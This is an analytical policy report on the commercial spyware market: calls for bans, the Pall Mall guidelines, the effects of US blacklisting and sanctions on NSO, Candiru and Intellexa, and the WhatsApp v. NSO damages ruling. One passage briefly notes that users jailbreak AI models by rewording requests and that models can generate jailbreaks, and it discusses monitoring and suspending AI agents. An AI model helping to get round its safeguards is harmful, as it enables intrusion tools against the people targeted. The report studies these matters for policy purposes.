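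Many rights groups want the trade to stop, at least for a time. After journalists revealed the scale of Pegasus targeting, the International Commission of Jurists' *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts* (2021) called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology. *Secret surveillance* (2023), a statement from the digital rights group Access Now, asked for a moratorium until rigorous safeguards were in place. In it, Natalia Krapiva, one of the group's lawyers, said the use of spyware "can never be justified", which is hard to reconcile with a temporary ban.

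The *Spyware position paper* (2025) from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, avoids that difficulty. EDRi argues that the dangers are inherent in the technology, so no safeguard can make it compatible with fundamental rights. It wants the EU to ban the development, production, sale, export and use of spyware. The SHARE Foundation (2025), which has documented spyware in Serbia, opposes the kind of regulation that Ní Aoláin and Jones propose. It considers spyware already illegal under laws against malware, and fears that any special rule short of a total ban would contain broad exceptions and so legalise spyware in practice.

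In *Harmonizing Recent Campaigns to Tame the Hacking Marketplace*, Landi (2024) considers an outright ban untenable because security researchers use the same tools to find weaknesses and governments need some of them for national security. Her point about researchers is a strong argument against banning hacking tools in general, but a weaker one against EDRi's proposal to ban only spyware, with a clear definition. Her point about governments applies to both bans, though EDRi answers that this need does not outweigh the harm.

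Even a binding rule needs governments that are willing to apply it. A week after the lawyers' panel launched its advice on spyware, Amirfar's fellow deputy chair, Can Yeginsu, told a conference, "I don't think we need new laws. We have the laws." He thought the missing element was leadership by states. The International Bar Association's *High Level Panel of Legal Experts on Media Freedom* records his remark. He was talking about protecting journalists in general, so he wasn't necessarily disagreeing with Amirfar about spyware.

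### Shape a lawful market

Governments that lack advanced tools of their own will want to keep buying them, and even Landi, who favours tighter control, expects this. If they will buy anyway, the practical choice is whether the market has standards.

Shires distinguishes two ways of describing the problem. People who talk about proliferation think too many users have intrusion tools, and they want to limit the market's growth. People who talk about misuse care less about the number of users than about what they do, and they want to steer the market away from certain uses. The case for a lawful market rests mainly on the second description. It also covers governments as customers and investors, not just as regulators, and Shires wants them to follow the same policy in every role, so that a state that condemned a vendor's conduct would also stop buying from it.

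He also wants states to acknowledge openly that they hack for military, security and police purposes, and to hold the tools they build to standards at least as high as those for the tools they buy. His aim is a market in which only states break into systems without permission, and only when it is necessary, proportionate and lawful. The British foreign ministry, which co-leads the Pall Mall Process, funded the research, though the views are his own.

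The Pall Mall governments have taken a similar course, with a voluntary code for states in 2025 and guidelines for companies, which they completed on 11 November 2026. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that the United States signed up to the guidelines the same week. The British and French foreign ministries said they wanted to "disincentivise irresponsible activity", make the trade more transparent to regulators and customers, and make clear to businesses what is expected of them. The assumption is that some sellers want to be respectable and will change their conduct if they know what respectable buyers require.

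Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber policy, thinks investors can put some of the pressure on spyware vendors. *Good News* (Uren, 2025) responds to the Atlantic Council's finding that American investment in spyware had risen sharply, which the Council saw as undermining US efforts to restrain the market. Uren sees an opportunity, because American investors have reasons to keep their companies on good terms with Washington. A well-behaved vendor may win government contracts, while sanctions can destroy much of a vendor's value. He therefore thinks the government should tell investors in advance what it considers reckless, and that this would work better than punishing firms afterwards.

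Uren's example is Paragon, a vendor that had sought a list of allied countries it could sell to without US objection. Its spyware was still involved in the targeting of journalists and activists in Italy, after which Paragon cut ties with the Italian government, reportedly for breach of contract. Uren sees this as a company trying to limit abuse. That is a fair reading of how Paragon behaved after the targeting came to light, but the case also shows that a vendor can choose its customers with Washington's approval in mind and still supply one that misuses the product. Uren's argument works only if Washington has a clear position for investors to follow, and in September 2025 he saw no convincing evidence that the Trump administration cared enough about abusive spyware to make it a priority. Washington took a step towards a clear position a year later by signing the Pall Mall guidelines, which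 are voluntary.

Some US officials also want a lawful market so that private firms can attack on the government's behalf. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" through incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then said he did not mean companies running offensive campaigns. But on 12 August the White House issued a memorandum setting up a programme for selected American companies to run such campaigns. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) calls this a major shift in policy.

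The programme targets transnational criminal organisations. Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain Cyber Operations* explains that companies will need government approval for surveillance and for attacks that disrupt or destroy infrastructure. Their contracts may require a bond of $1 million or more, conditional on their compliance with the terms. Supporters argue that there is little reason to exclude large companies, which already have the skills and infrastructure and, in some cases, intelligence as good as a state's. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that private firms have long worked under federal contracts for offensive operations.

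People who favour a lawful market therefore disagree about what it should allow. Shires's rule is against hiring companies for independent unpermissioned intrusions. Whether the American programme breaks that rule depends on how closely officials direct each operation. If they approve a target and leave the rest to the company, the programme comes close to licensed hacking for hire.

### Put the effort into safeguards and defence

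Csernatoni and Pawlak, who write about Europe's response to AI agents, give reasons to doubt that anybody can tell which products are intrusion tools, as rules for sellers require. The abilities that make a language model good at writing and analysing software also make it useful for breaking into systems. A government can blacklist a spyware vendor without affecting ordinary software firms, but it can't as easily remove the offensive abilities from a general-purpose model.

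Csernatoni and Pawlak also doubt that AI providers can prevent misuse on their own. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can jailbreak them by wording or framing a request so that the model complies anyway. Jailbreaking used to take specialist skill, but models can now generate effective jailbreaks themselves. A government may also press a provider to loosen its limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused, but Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that European organisations cannot treat an American company's commitments as a stable substitute for their own controls.

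Testing a product before sale does not solve the problem either, because an agent's behaviour varies with the tools it has and the material it reads. An agent that passes a test today may act less safely in another setting next month. Csernatoni and Pawlak want more of the effort to go into controlling agents once they are running. Organisations would limit what an agent can reach, log its actions, monitor it as it works, report serious failures and be able to suspend it. Europe would also invest in backups, recovery and AI systems that detect and contain intrusions faster. Hospitals, utilities and local authorities would need particular help because they often have the fewest staff and spare systems.

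The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* offers another argument for this course. It predicts that AI will give attackers openings in the short term but defenders the advantage in the long term. If so, money spent on defence would buy more protection over time. Defences also work no matter how the attacker got the tool, as the software fixes that stopped Coruna did.

The case for monitoring agents during use is narrower. An organisation can log and restrict the agents it runs itself, which helps when an outsider tries to turn one of them against it. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private machines won't apply these controls. Csernatoni and Pawlak would counter such attackers through defence and control of the outside services that agents need to run. They want rules on who may have high-risk access to these services, legal authority to cut off hostile users, and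 international limits on autonomous cyber weapons. They therefore consider controls on sellers insufficient, but do not claim that they are useless.

### Which views can be combined

Blacklisting and supply-chain regulation are easy to combine. Better information about owners and investors would help officials keep a blacklist current, and Feldstein and Kot already ask for some of it. Supply-chain rules also need some penalty for the firms they expose, which a blacklist or sanctions could provide.

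Landi argued in 2024 that American penalties and the Pall Mall Process complement each other, although they rest on different ideas of how change happens. The United States had acted against a few spyware firms with the support of a small group of countries. Britain and France had brought together a larger group to discuss a wider range of tools, but had not yet passed restrictions of their own. She proposed that governments sign both the American-led joint statement on spyware and the Pall Mall Process, and carry out specific measures on a shared timetable. Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* called the Pall Mall code promising and urged civil society to hold the 25 governments behind it to their commitments.

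Binding rules can also apply to a lawful market. *Regulating Commercial Spyware* (Lubin, 2023) accepts that a legitimate spyware market can exist but argues that only a binding legal framework, one that gives a role to others besides states, can regulate it effectively. Some rights campaigners work on the voluntary rules while asking for stronger ones. Starks quotes Krapiva as saying that Access Now had pushed for mandatory kill switches in the Pall Mall guidelines and would keep working with the process. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants binding conditions on public procurement, which would legally require governments to act on their good intentions as customers.

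A permanent ban is incompatible with a lawful market, because a government can't reward vendors for good conduct in a trade it forbids. A moratorium is compatible with a lawful market only if it can end. The Atlantic Council's and Uren's views on American money also conflict, because officials can't treat the same investment as both a problem to screen out and a useful source of influence unless they can reliably tell good investors from bad ones. Defence doesn't conflict with any of the other approaches, but it competes with them for money and political attention.

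### Five questions for the record

The views differ partly in their values. For example, EDRi and the Pall Mall governments disagree about whether any state should use spyware. The views also depend on the answers to five factual questions.

- **Does pressure on named firms shrink supply or move it?** Feldstein and Kot expect other firms to fill some of the gap, but think that abusive buyers may end up with poorer tools. The Atlantic Council expects the same people to keep selling through new companies.
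- **Do courts add a real cost?** Ní Aoláin and Jones want victims to be able to sue vendors. Lawsuits will deter little if a vendor can treat damages as a business expense or keep its assets out of reach.
- **Does licensing stop bad sales?** Binding rules would depend on national governments to enforce them. If those governments have used their existing powers to approve exports to abusive buyers, a stricter text may not change their decisions.
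- **Do governments restrain themselves as buyers?** The case for a lawful market requires them to refuse a useful product because of how its vendor behaves, and to limit their own agencies' use of what they buy.
- **Can anyone press AI sellers at the same points?** A spyware vendor needs exploits, investors and customers who will pay millions, and it has to keep its product working. A seller of AI agents may depend on a model provider and a cloud company instead, or on neither if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

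## Did blacklisting and sanctions shrink spyware vendors or move them?

Pressure on a vendor shrinks the spyware trade if governments end up with fewer or worse intrusion tools. It merely moves the trade if the same people keep supplying the same governments from another company or country. The two outcomes can look alike from outside because the named firm gets smaller in both cases. The best-documented cases are NSO, Candiru and Intellexa, and the United States did not use the same measures against all three.

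### What each measure forbids

Suppliers must get a licence from the Commerce Department before exporting to a firm on the Entity List. The rule covers software as well as goods, and it binds foreign companies that want to pass American items on to the firm. NSO and Candiru face a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). This means the department will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

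Most other dealings remain legal. The listing does not freeze the firm's money or stop Americans from owning its shares, lending to it or buying its products. Other governments can keep buying its spyware. Banks and customers may still avoid the firm, and The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* counts "significant reputational damage" among the effects of a listing. The list also covers only foreign companies (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*), so a vendor that became American might escape it. Otherwise, a firm that wants to come off the list has to satisfy a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and other agencies.

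Treasury sanctions go much further because they bar Americans from dealing with a sanctioned company at all, so an American fund could not legally buy it or lend it money. Foreign banks often turn sanctioned companies away too, to avoid risking their own access to dollars.

In April 2024, the United States introduced visa restrictions for the misuse of commercial spyware. These apply to individuals, so they can keep an executive out of the country but do not restrict the company or its money. Some in the industry evidently mind them. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that spyware firms have hired consultants to get visa bans lifted, among other things.

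In March 2023, President Biden also signed an executive order restricting federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. This closed off a rich customer to vendors that the U.S. government considered a risk.

### NSO

The Commerce Department blacklisted NSO in November 2021, when the company was already deep in debt. NSO had borrowed roughly $500 million to buy back shares from the private equity fund Francisco Partners, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. The credit rating agency Moody's downgraded NSO later that month and warned of a growing risk of default. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

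NSO's lenders restructured the company and in March 2023 handed it to one of its founders, Omri Lavie. Three months later Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer who had joined the board of NSO's holding company, tried to buy NSO and failed. People familiar with the business told Calcalist that NSO lost money for years after it was blacklisted, and that under Lavie it came close to breaking even and then made a slight profit.

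Simonds's second attempt to take control of NSO succeeded. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that an American group had invested "tens of millions of dollars" and taken control, according to SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025). Calcalist expected the deal to clear NSO's debt. If it did, the lenders probably bore much of the loss, while the new owners got the staff and technology without the debt. A company's spyware can remain available to customers even when its owners and creditors lose a great deal of money.

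NSO has also spent heavily on lobbying in Washington. Panagiotopoulos counts at least $7.6 million in fees between 2020 and 2024, and the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the company spent $1.5 million in 2022. The lobbying did not sway the Biden administration. In May 2025, officials on President Trump's National Security Council also turned away NSO's lobbyists, saying the company had not been open about why it wanted to meet.

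That November NSO appointed David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, to lead it. *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025) reports that on his first day he promised to work for NSO's removal from the list, which he called a political punishment. Panagiotopoulos thinks American ownership, perhaps followed by an American corporate structure, might make removal unnecessary. Rep. Summer Lee's office has published her letter asking the Commerce Department about the purchase and about possible use of NSO's spyware by federal police.

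NSO was still on the list in March 2026, and its Pegasus spyware was still in use. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab concluded "with high confidence" that a device belonging to the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had publicly backed Serbia's student protests, was infected with Pegasus in 2026. This was the second confirmed Pegasus infection in Serbia that year. The attack used a zero-click exploit, which needs no action by the target. Since phone makers' updates keep breaking NSO's infection methods, the attack is good evidence that the company could still find or buy advanced exploits more than four years after the listing.

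### How much of NSO's decline came from the listing

NSO had other problems around the time of its listing. It was already in debt, journalists had revealed the scale of Pegasus targeting earlier in 2021, and WhatsApp had been suing it since 2019. Israel, which must approve NSO's exports, could also have reduced its customer base by refusing licences.

The outcome of the WhatsApp case came too late to explain the early losses. In October 2025, the judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users and cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). Legal fees and the fear of a large award may have hurt NSO sooner.

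The effect of bad publicity is harder to separate from that of the listing, because the publicity gave officials a reason to list the company and customers a reason to leave. The bad publicity has also continued. On 2 December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had had "full access" to what the previous government collected with Pegasus, a day after prosecutors announced charges against nine people over its use. Starks (2026) notes in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond this time. An intelligence agency choosing a supplier would care about that allegation whether or not the Commerce Department had listed NSO.

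NSO has spent years trying to reverse the listing, which is some evidence that the listing mattered. Not all of the lobbying money counts as evidence, because the campaign began before the listing. Friedman also has an obvious reason to blame the company's troubles on a political decision instead of its customers' conduct. Still, American disapproval ended the L3Harris deal when NSO badly needed a buyer. The listing most likely deepened a crisis that debt and scandal had started. It seems to have worked mainly by frightening lenders and buyers, and there is much less evidence that a lack of American parts harmed Pegasus.

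### Candiru

The US put Candiru on the Entity List on the same day as NSO. Candiru was a smaller and more secretive company that sold spyware for Windows computers and, later, phones. According to court filings cited in Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru's DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*, it had 70 employees and revenue of $20–30 million in 2018, with another $367 million in pending deals. A 2019 share sale valued it at about $90 million.

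Between 2017 and 2020 the company changed its legal name four times, ending as Saito Tech. These changes came before the US blacklisting, so they can't have been a response to it, but they show that the company could take on a new identity about once a year.

Candiru retained a Washington law firm from 2021 to 2024. According to the lobbying disclosures that Panagiotopoulos examined, it hired the firm to get off the list and "to obtain items subject to US export controls". The second purpose is the most direct evidence in any of the three cases that a listed vendor felt the lack of American goods.

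Integrity Partners, an American investment fund, agreed to pay up to $30 million for Candiru's assets and moved them, along with all the employees, to a new company that was not on the blacklist, according to Calcalist's *Blacklisted spyware firm Candiru acquired by Integrity Partners in $30 million deal*. The fund paid $10 million when the staff moved, in the first stage of the deal. The rest depended on approval to transfer Candiru's export licences. Recorded Future suspects that the new company is Integrity Labs, registered in Herzliya, Israel, in December 2024. Its director appears to be a partner in the fund.

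The Atlantic Council describes the same deal as an American investment in a listed company and calls it a contradiction in US policy. But Calcalist reports that the buyer took the business and left the listed company behind. If so, a ban on investing in listed firms would not cover the new company unless officials listed it too. Treasury sanctions on Candiru could have stopped the purchase by barring an American fund from dealing with the seller. Candiru was still on the Entity List in April 2026, and Panagiotopoulos could not yet say how the deal would affect its legal position.

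The business appears to have shrunk before it moved, since the $30 million price was a third of the 2019 valuation. The comparison is inexact because the price covered assets and staff, while the valuation covered the whole company. Calcalist attributes the decline to the US blacklisting and the loss of export licences, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Some customers evidently stayed with Candiru. As of June 2025, Recorded Future had identified eight groups of servers linked to the company's spyware and judged that five were very likely still active, including those linked to Hungary and Saudi Arabia. Researchers had already traced Candiru's infrastructure to both countries in 2021. The group linked to Indonesia had stopped operating in November 2024, and the status of two linked to Azerbaijan was unclear. Recorded Future concluded that Candiru had "proven resilient".

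### Intellexa and the Predator servers

The United States put more pressure on Intellexa. The Commerce Department blacklisted Intellexa and Cytrox in July 2023. In March 2024, the Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian, Sara Hamou and five of the group's companies, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. In September, it sanctioned five more people and Aliada Group, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Treasury said Aliada had enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions for the network, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Intellexa Executives as Surveillance Spyware Crackdown Expands*.

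Intellexa is also the vendor whose technical activity outsiders have followed most closely. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, counted Predator's delivery servers, the machines that a target's phone contacts first. These servers probably delivered the exploit, and many hosted websites that imitated a source the target might trust, such as a local news outlet. Researchers find these servers from patterns in how the operators register web addresses and configure servers, and by watching traffic between the delivery servers and the relays behind them.

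According to Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024), the number of active Predator servers dropped sharply after 2 October 2023, when Sekoia, a French security firm, published a description of the network. The operators began rebuilding it in the middle of that month, and it was stable again by early January 2024. Around the start of March, Recorded Future and Sekoia each published an account of the new network. The operators dismantled most of it over the following weekend, according to CyberScoop's *Predator spyware infrastructure taken down after exposure*.

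The Treasury announced its first sanctions on the Tuesday after that weekend, days after the servers went down, according to The Record's *US sanctions Predator spyware makers for targeting gov't officials*. Accounts that credit the sanctions with the drop therefore have the order wrong. Both sharp falls followed publication by researchers. The October fall came more than two months after the Entity List entry of July 2023.

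Sanctions may have slowed the recovery. After the exposure in October 2023, the operators began rebuilding within about two weeks and finished in less than three months. After March 2024, they added servers only gradually until growth picked up in June. Google researcher Clement Lecigne said the sanctions had "definitely caused a bit of harm", SC Media reported. He thought that Intellexa might have lost some customers and that its dealings with exploit suppliers had suffered.

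But the operators were also adding another relay between the delivery servers and the customer to hide which country was spying, and that work could also have slowed them. Recorded Future gives three likely causes for the overall decline: public exposure, political action including sanctions, and the rising difficulty and cost of breaking into phones.

Intellexa had already begun to return when people were discussing its silence. In July 2024 CyberScoop's *Sanctioned and exposed, Predator spyware maker group has gone awfully quiet* reported that researchers thought sanctions and exposure had weakened the firm. Recorded Future later established that Intellexa's new network had more than doubled between 1 June and 1 August. Someone had been registering web addresses for it since early January, two months before the old network came down. Much of the growth served one or more customers in Angola,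 and Recorded Future found signs of a customer in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that it had not seen before.

The pattern repeated in the autumn. Activity linked to Congo seems to have stopped about two weeks after Recorded Future described it in September 2024, and the suspected operator in Angola seems to have stopped around the same time. Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) attributes such halts mainly to publicity, but the Treasury announced its second round of sanctions in the same month, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The suspected Angolan operator resumed in early 2025. An operator in Mozambique had started in the first half of 2024, during or soon after the first sanctions, and was still active in June 2025.

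Even so, fewer operators seemed to be using Predator by then. CyberScoop reported that, according to Recorded Future, activity remained below its earlier level.

### What the server counts miss

Server counts don't measure customers, sales or infected phones, because one operator may use many servers to watch a few people while another may use only a few servers. The counts also don't show prices or contracts under negotiation.

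More seriously, researchers can count only the servers they recognise, and the operators read the researchers' published reports. After late 2023, operators gradually stopped using web addresses that imitated news sites and chose ones made of two or more random English words. They also spread their servers over more hosting companies and put up fake error pages and login screens. If the count falls after such changes, customers may have left, or researchers may have lost track of them. The quiet months of 2024 were partly due to researchers losing track of customers.

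Some writers have instead overstated the role of evasion. Security Affairs' *Predator spyware operation is back with a new infrastructure* says Recorded Future's findings show that the decline in Predator activity was probably due to evasion. Recorded Future did describe better evasion, but it also thought that exposure and sanctions had hurt Intellexa and its customers.

In December 2025, Recorded Future and Google still disagreed about how Intellexa, the maker of Predator spyware, was doing. Recorded Future thought Predator use had slowed during the year, though new naming habits might be hiding an increase, according to The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq*. *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) reproduces a Google post from the same day, which declared that Intellexa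 was "evading restrictions and thriving". Google studied different evidence, the zero-day exploits that Intellexa used, and warned several hundred account holders, in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, that they were likely targets.

Both could be right, because a vendor with fewer customers can still have excellent exploits and many targets. But a single round of warnings is weaker evidence of growth than "thriving" implies, because it does not show a trend. Google's findings do show that sanctions had not cut Intellexa off from working exploits.

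Meanwhile, the Intellexa group had kept its ability to deliver. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* uses trade records to identify a company that had shipped the group's products to clients and was linked to Czech firms around Intellexa. Companies in Kazakhstan and the Philippines seem to have handled imports.

That same month, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, according to OffSeq's *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Three Individuals Linked to Intellexa*. Dilian was not among them. The Treasury had earlier identified Harpaz as a top executive and Gambazzi as the beneficial owner of Thalestris, the company with the rights to distribute Predator. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives linked to Intellexa in February 2026.

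### Did the market grow anyway?

If other vendors took over the business these three lost, the pressure moved the trade even where it hurt the individual firms. Apple made this argument when it dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024. It told the court that numerous other companies had "partly supplanted" NSO, so even a complete victory would achieve less than it would have in 2021. Apple had a reason to stress this point because it was explaining why it wanted to drop the case, but it also sees attacks on iPhones by many vendors.

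Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* (2024) judged that government efforts had largely failed and that vendors had learned from them to hide better. It based this on the return of Predator and the Atlantic Council's survey of the market.

People now cite the second edition of that survey, published in September 2025, as evidence that the market is growing. It covers 561 entities in 46 countries, compared with 435 in 42 countries a year earlier. The survey also describes the market as growing, but these totals are poor evidence of growth.

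The survey counts every entity known to have been in the market at any time between 1992 and 2024. Firms that close stay in the total, so it can rise even if the industry shrinks. The updated edition added 130 entities, but only 43 of them were established in 2024. The other 87 already existed, and the first edition had missed them or their links to spyware. They include resellers of Pegasus in Mexico that had been operating since at least 2011.

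Most of the additions are individuals (55) or investors (34), and just four are vendors. The dataset marks a firm as active if researchers found neither activity in 2024 nor a record of closure. That rule is reasonable for a secretive trade, but it means the data will be slow to show when a vendor has quietly closed, which might be the result of successful pressure.

The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, and the Atlantic Council says that all 31 reportedly invested in spyware companies in the past year. The Record lists 26 investors for Israel and 12 for Italy. The Atlantic Council also says that the United States has three times as many investors as the next three countries, which can't be right if Israel has 26, unless the comparison covers only new investors. The survey counts investors, not dollars, so a fund with a small stake counts as much as one that buys a whole company,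 and a group of funds that makes one purchase together adds several to the total.

Even with these limits, the number is evidence that blacklisting did not stop Americans from investing in spyware. In late 2024 AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon, which was not on the list. Integrity Partners bought Candiru's business and Simonds's group bought NSO, although Candiru and NSO were both listed. The listing may have helped these two buyers, because it lowered the price of the companies and an American owner could hope to have it lifted or to work around it. Ownership of NSO and of Candiru's business therefore moved to the United States, which had blacklisted them, while the engineers, as far as anyone has reported, stayed in Israel.

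The vendors' customers did not run out of exploits either. Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups in its 2025 count, so a general collapse of the trade seems unlikely.

### When the pressure hurt

NSO suffered most visibly, and it had the most to lose in the West. It owed money to lenders who could take control of the company, and it wanted American police forces as customers. Candiru wanted to buy American goods. Intellexa, according to Lecigne, lost some goodwill among the firms that sold it exploits. A vendor with local banks, friendly customers and suppliers who never visit the United States would have suffered much less. Recorded Future attributes Predator's survival partly to demand from countries that face export restrictions and so have fewer vendors to choose from.

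The choice of measure also mattered. The Entity List works best on a firm that needs American technology or mainstream finance, and it did not stop NSO and Candiru from selling themselves to American buyers. Sanctions would block such sales, but officials have to keep finding and adding each new shipper and holding company a vendor uses.

Unlike blacklisting or sanctions, exposure by researchers forced Intellexa to abandon working equipment within days, twice in six months. Each time, the effect wore off after a few months and the operators learned what to change, but exposure cost them money and made customers fear discovery. It would probably hurt a vendor more if the vendor also had trouble replacing what it lost, and sanctions on suppliers could make replacement harder. The slow spring of 2024 fits this, but one case is weak evidence.

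Pressure also depends on vendors believing that it will last. A company that expects the next administration to relent has reason to hire lobbyists, cut costs and wait. NSO waited out the Biden administration, found owners and a chairman who might please the next one, and continued to sell. The Trump administration has sent mixed signals. It reportedly does not plan to rescind the order on federal use of spyware, but it lifted the sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had not updated the Entity List since the previous October, the longest such gap in over a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. The delay was about China, not spyware, but without updates the list can't be used against a vendor that changes its name.

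On this record, American pressure made two vendors cheaper to buy and seems to have driven away some of the third's customers for a time. It also changed who owned NSO and Candiru's business. None of the three stopped supplying spyware, and no one has shown that the total supply fell.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could better distinguish shrinkage from relocation by tracking which tool each government used before its vendor came under pressure and which it used two years later. If Angola's security services, for example, had gone without, that would count as shrinkage, whereas buying an equivalent product from an unlisted firm would count as relocation. If they had bought something cruder, Feldstein and Kot would consider it a success, and researchers could check whether it was cruder by comparing how many phones each tool infected.

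Staff records would help too. The Atlantic Council already notes when directors and senior developers move between firms, and the same tracking could include ordinary engineers. Candiru's sale is unusually clear because a newspaper learned that every employee had moved. When a vendor closes, nobody may know whether its engineers left the industry or joined a competitor.

A price rise after sanctions would be weak evidence by itself that they shrank the supply of spyware, because exploits have been getting more expensive anyway as phones become harder to break into. Comparing the sales of listed and unlisted vendors over the same years would be more useful. If the listed vendors lost sales and the unlisted ones gained about as much, customers had moved from one group to the other. If both groups lost sales, the cause was probably something general, such as better phone security.

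Governments already have much of this information on file. The Atlantic Council recommends that states audit and publish their export licences and open up their company registers. Britain and the Czech Republic already let the public see a company's former names and officers. The registers in Israel, where NSO and Candiru are based, and in India, the British Virgin Islands, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico offer little or nothing.

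## What lawsuits and prosecutions achieved

A company or a victim can sue a spyware vendor without waiting for a government to act, and lawyers can then question the vendor's executives under oath. The longest and most informative case, WhatsApp's suit against NSO, began in 2019 and had reached an appeals court by 2026.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

In April and May 2019, NSO used WhatsApp's servers to attack the phones of about 1,400 people. According to Courthouse News's description of the complaint, the attack arrived as a WhatsApp call and could infect a phone even if nobody answered. WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued in California that October. They relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), a similar California law, and WhatsApp's terms of service.

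NSO first claimed immunity. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects foreign states from suits in American courts, and NSO argued that a firm acting for such states should share that protection. Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this argument in July 2020, as did the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in November 2021. The Ninth Circuit held that the Act rules out immunity for a company outside its definition of a foreign state. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Spyware vendors face growing backlash, legal setbacks* explains that immunity for vendors would have left victims with almost nobody to sue. Suing a state for hacking is already very hard, because the Act's exceptions fit cases such as a diplomat's traffic accident better than intelligence operations.

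In December 2024, Judge Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp on all three claims without a trial. NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app and built a modified version that sent spyware through WhatsApp's servers. Whenever WhatsApp blocked one method, whether on purpose or through an ordinary update, NSO developed another. WhatsApp's lawyers counted three methods and said that NSO, by its own estimate, had used them up to tens of thousands of times. They also said NSO continued after WhatsApp sued.

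NSO's executives supplied some of the most damaging evidence. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified in August 2024 that the company still had ways to install Pegasus. A month later, its head of research, Tamir Gazneli, answered "this is our business" when a lawyer asked whether NSO still put effort into getting around WhatsApp's security.

NSO had long maintained that its customers, not the company, operate Pegasus. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users* interprets the 2024 ruling as finding that NSO itself installed the spyware and extracted the data. But Hamilton later described NSO as installing the software and its clients as carrying out the surveillance. On either reading, a vendor that builds and runs the means of access can be liable even when a customer chooses the target.

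The court reached this result without seeing everything it had asked for. Hamilton described the evidence NSO handed over before trial as "limited discovery". In a brief supporting WhatsApp, Access Now (2026) and ten other organisations cite an Amnesty International report that Israel's government had tried to suppress disclosures in the case.

### How the damages fell from $167 million to $4 million

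In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory damages, the full amount it sought, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, by WhatsApp's law firm, Davis Polk, calls the verdict the largest reported in a civil case under either anti-hacking law. Five months later, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages by almost 98 per cent.

Her calculation appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). The US Constitution forbids grossly excessive punishment, and courts judge this partly by the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Hamilton followed a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision that sorts cases into three groups:

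- If the economic loss is significant and the conduct is not particularly egregious, the ratio can be at most 4 to 1.
- If the loss is significant and the conduct is more egregious, it can be up to 9 to 1.
- It can exceed 10 to 1 only if the loss is insignificant and the conduct is particularly egregious.

The jury's ratio was about 376 to 1. NSO argued for 4 to 1, which would have come to just under $1.8 million. Hamilton thought that $444,719 was a fairly insignificant sum for a company as large as WhatsApp, but this alone could not justify a higher ratio. She would also have had to find NSO's conduct particularly egregious. She declined, because courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful electronic surveillance in the smartphone era to say so. She did find it bad enough for the middle group, and because the intrusions had been repeated, deliberate and covert, she allowed the maximum:

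- 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471 in punitive damages
- $4,002,471 + $444,719 = $4,447,190 in total

The second figure is the final judgment, as Mealey's' *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) confirms.

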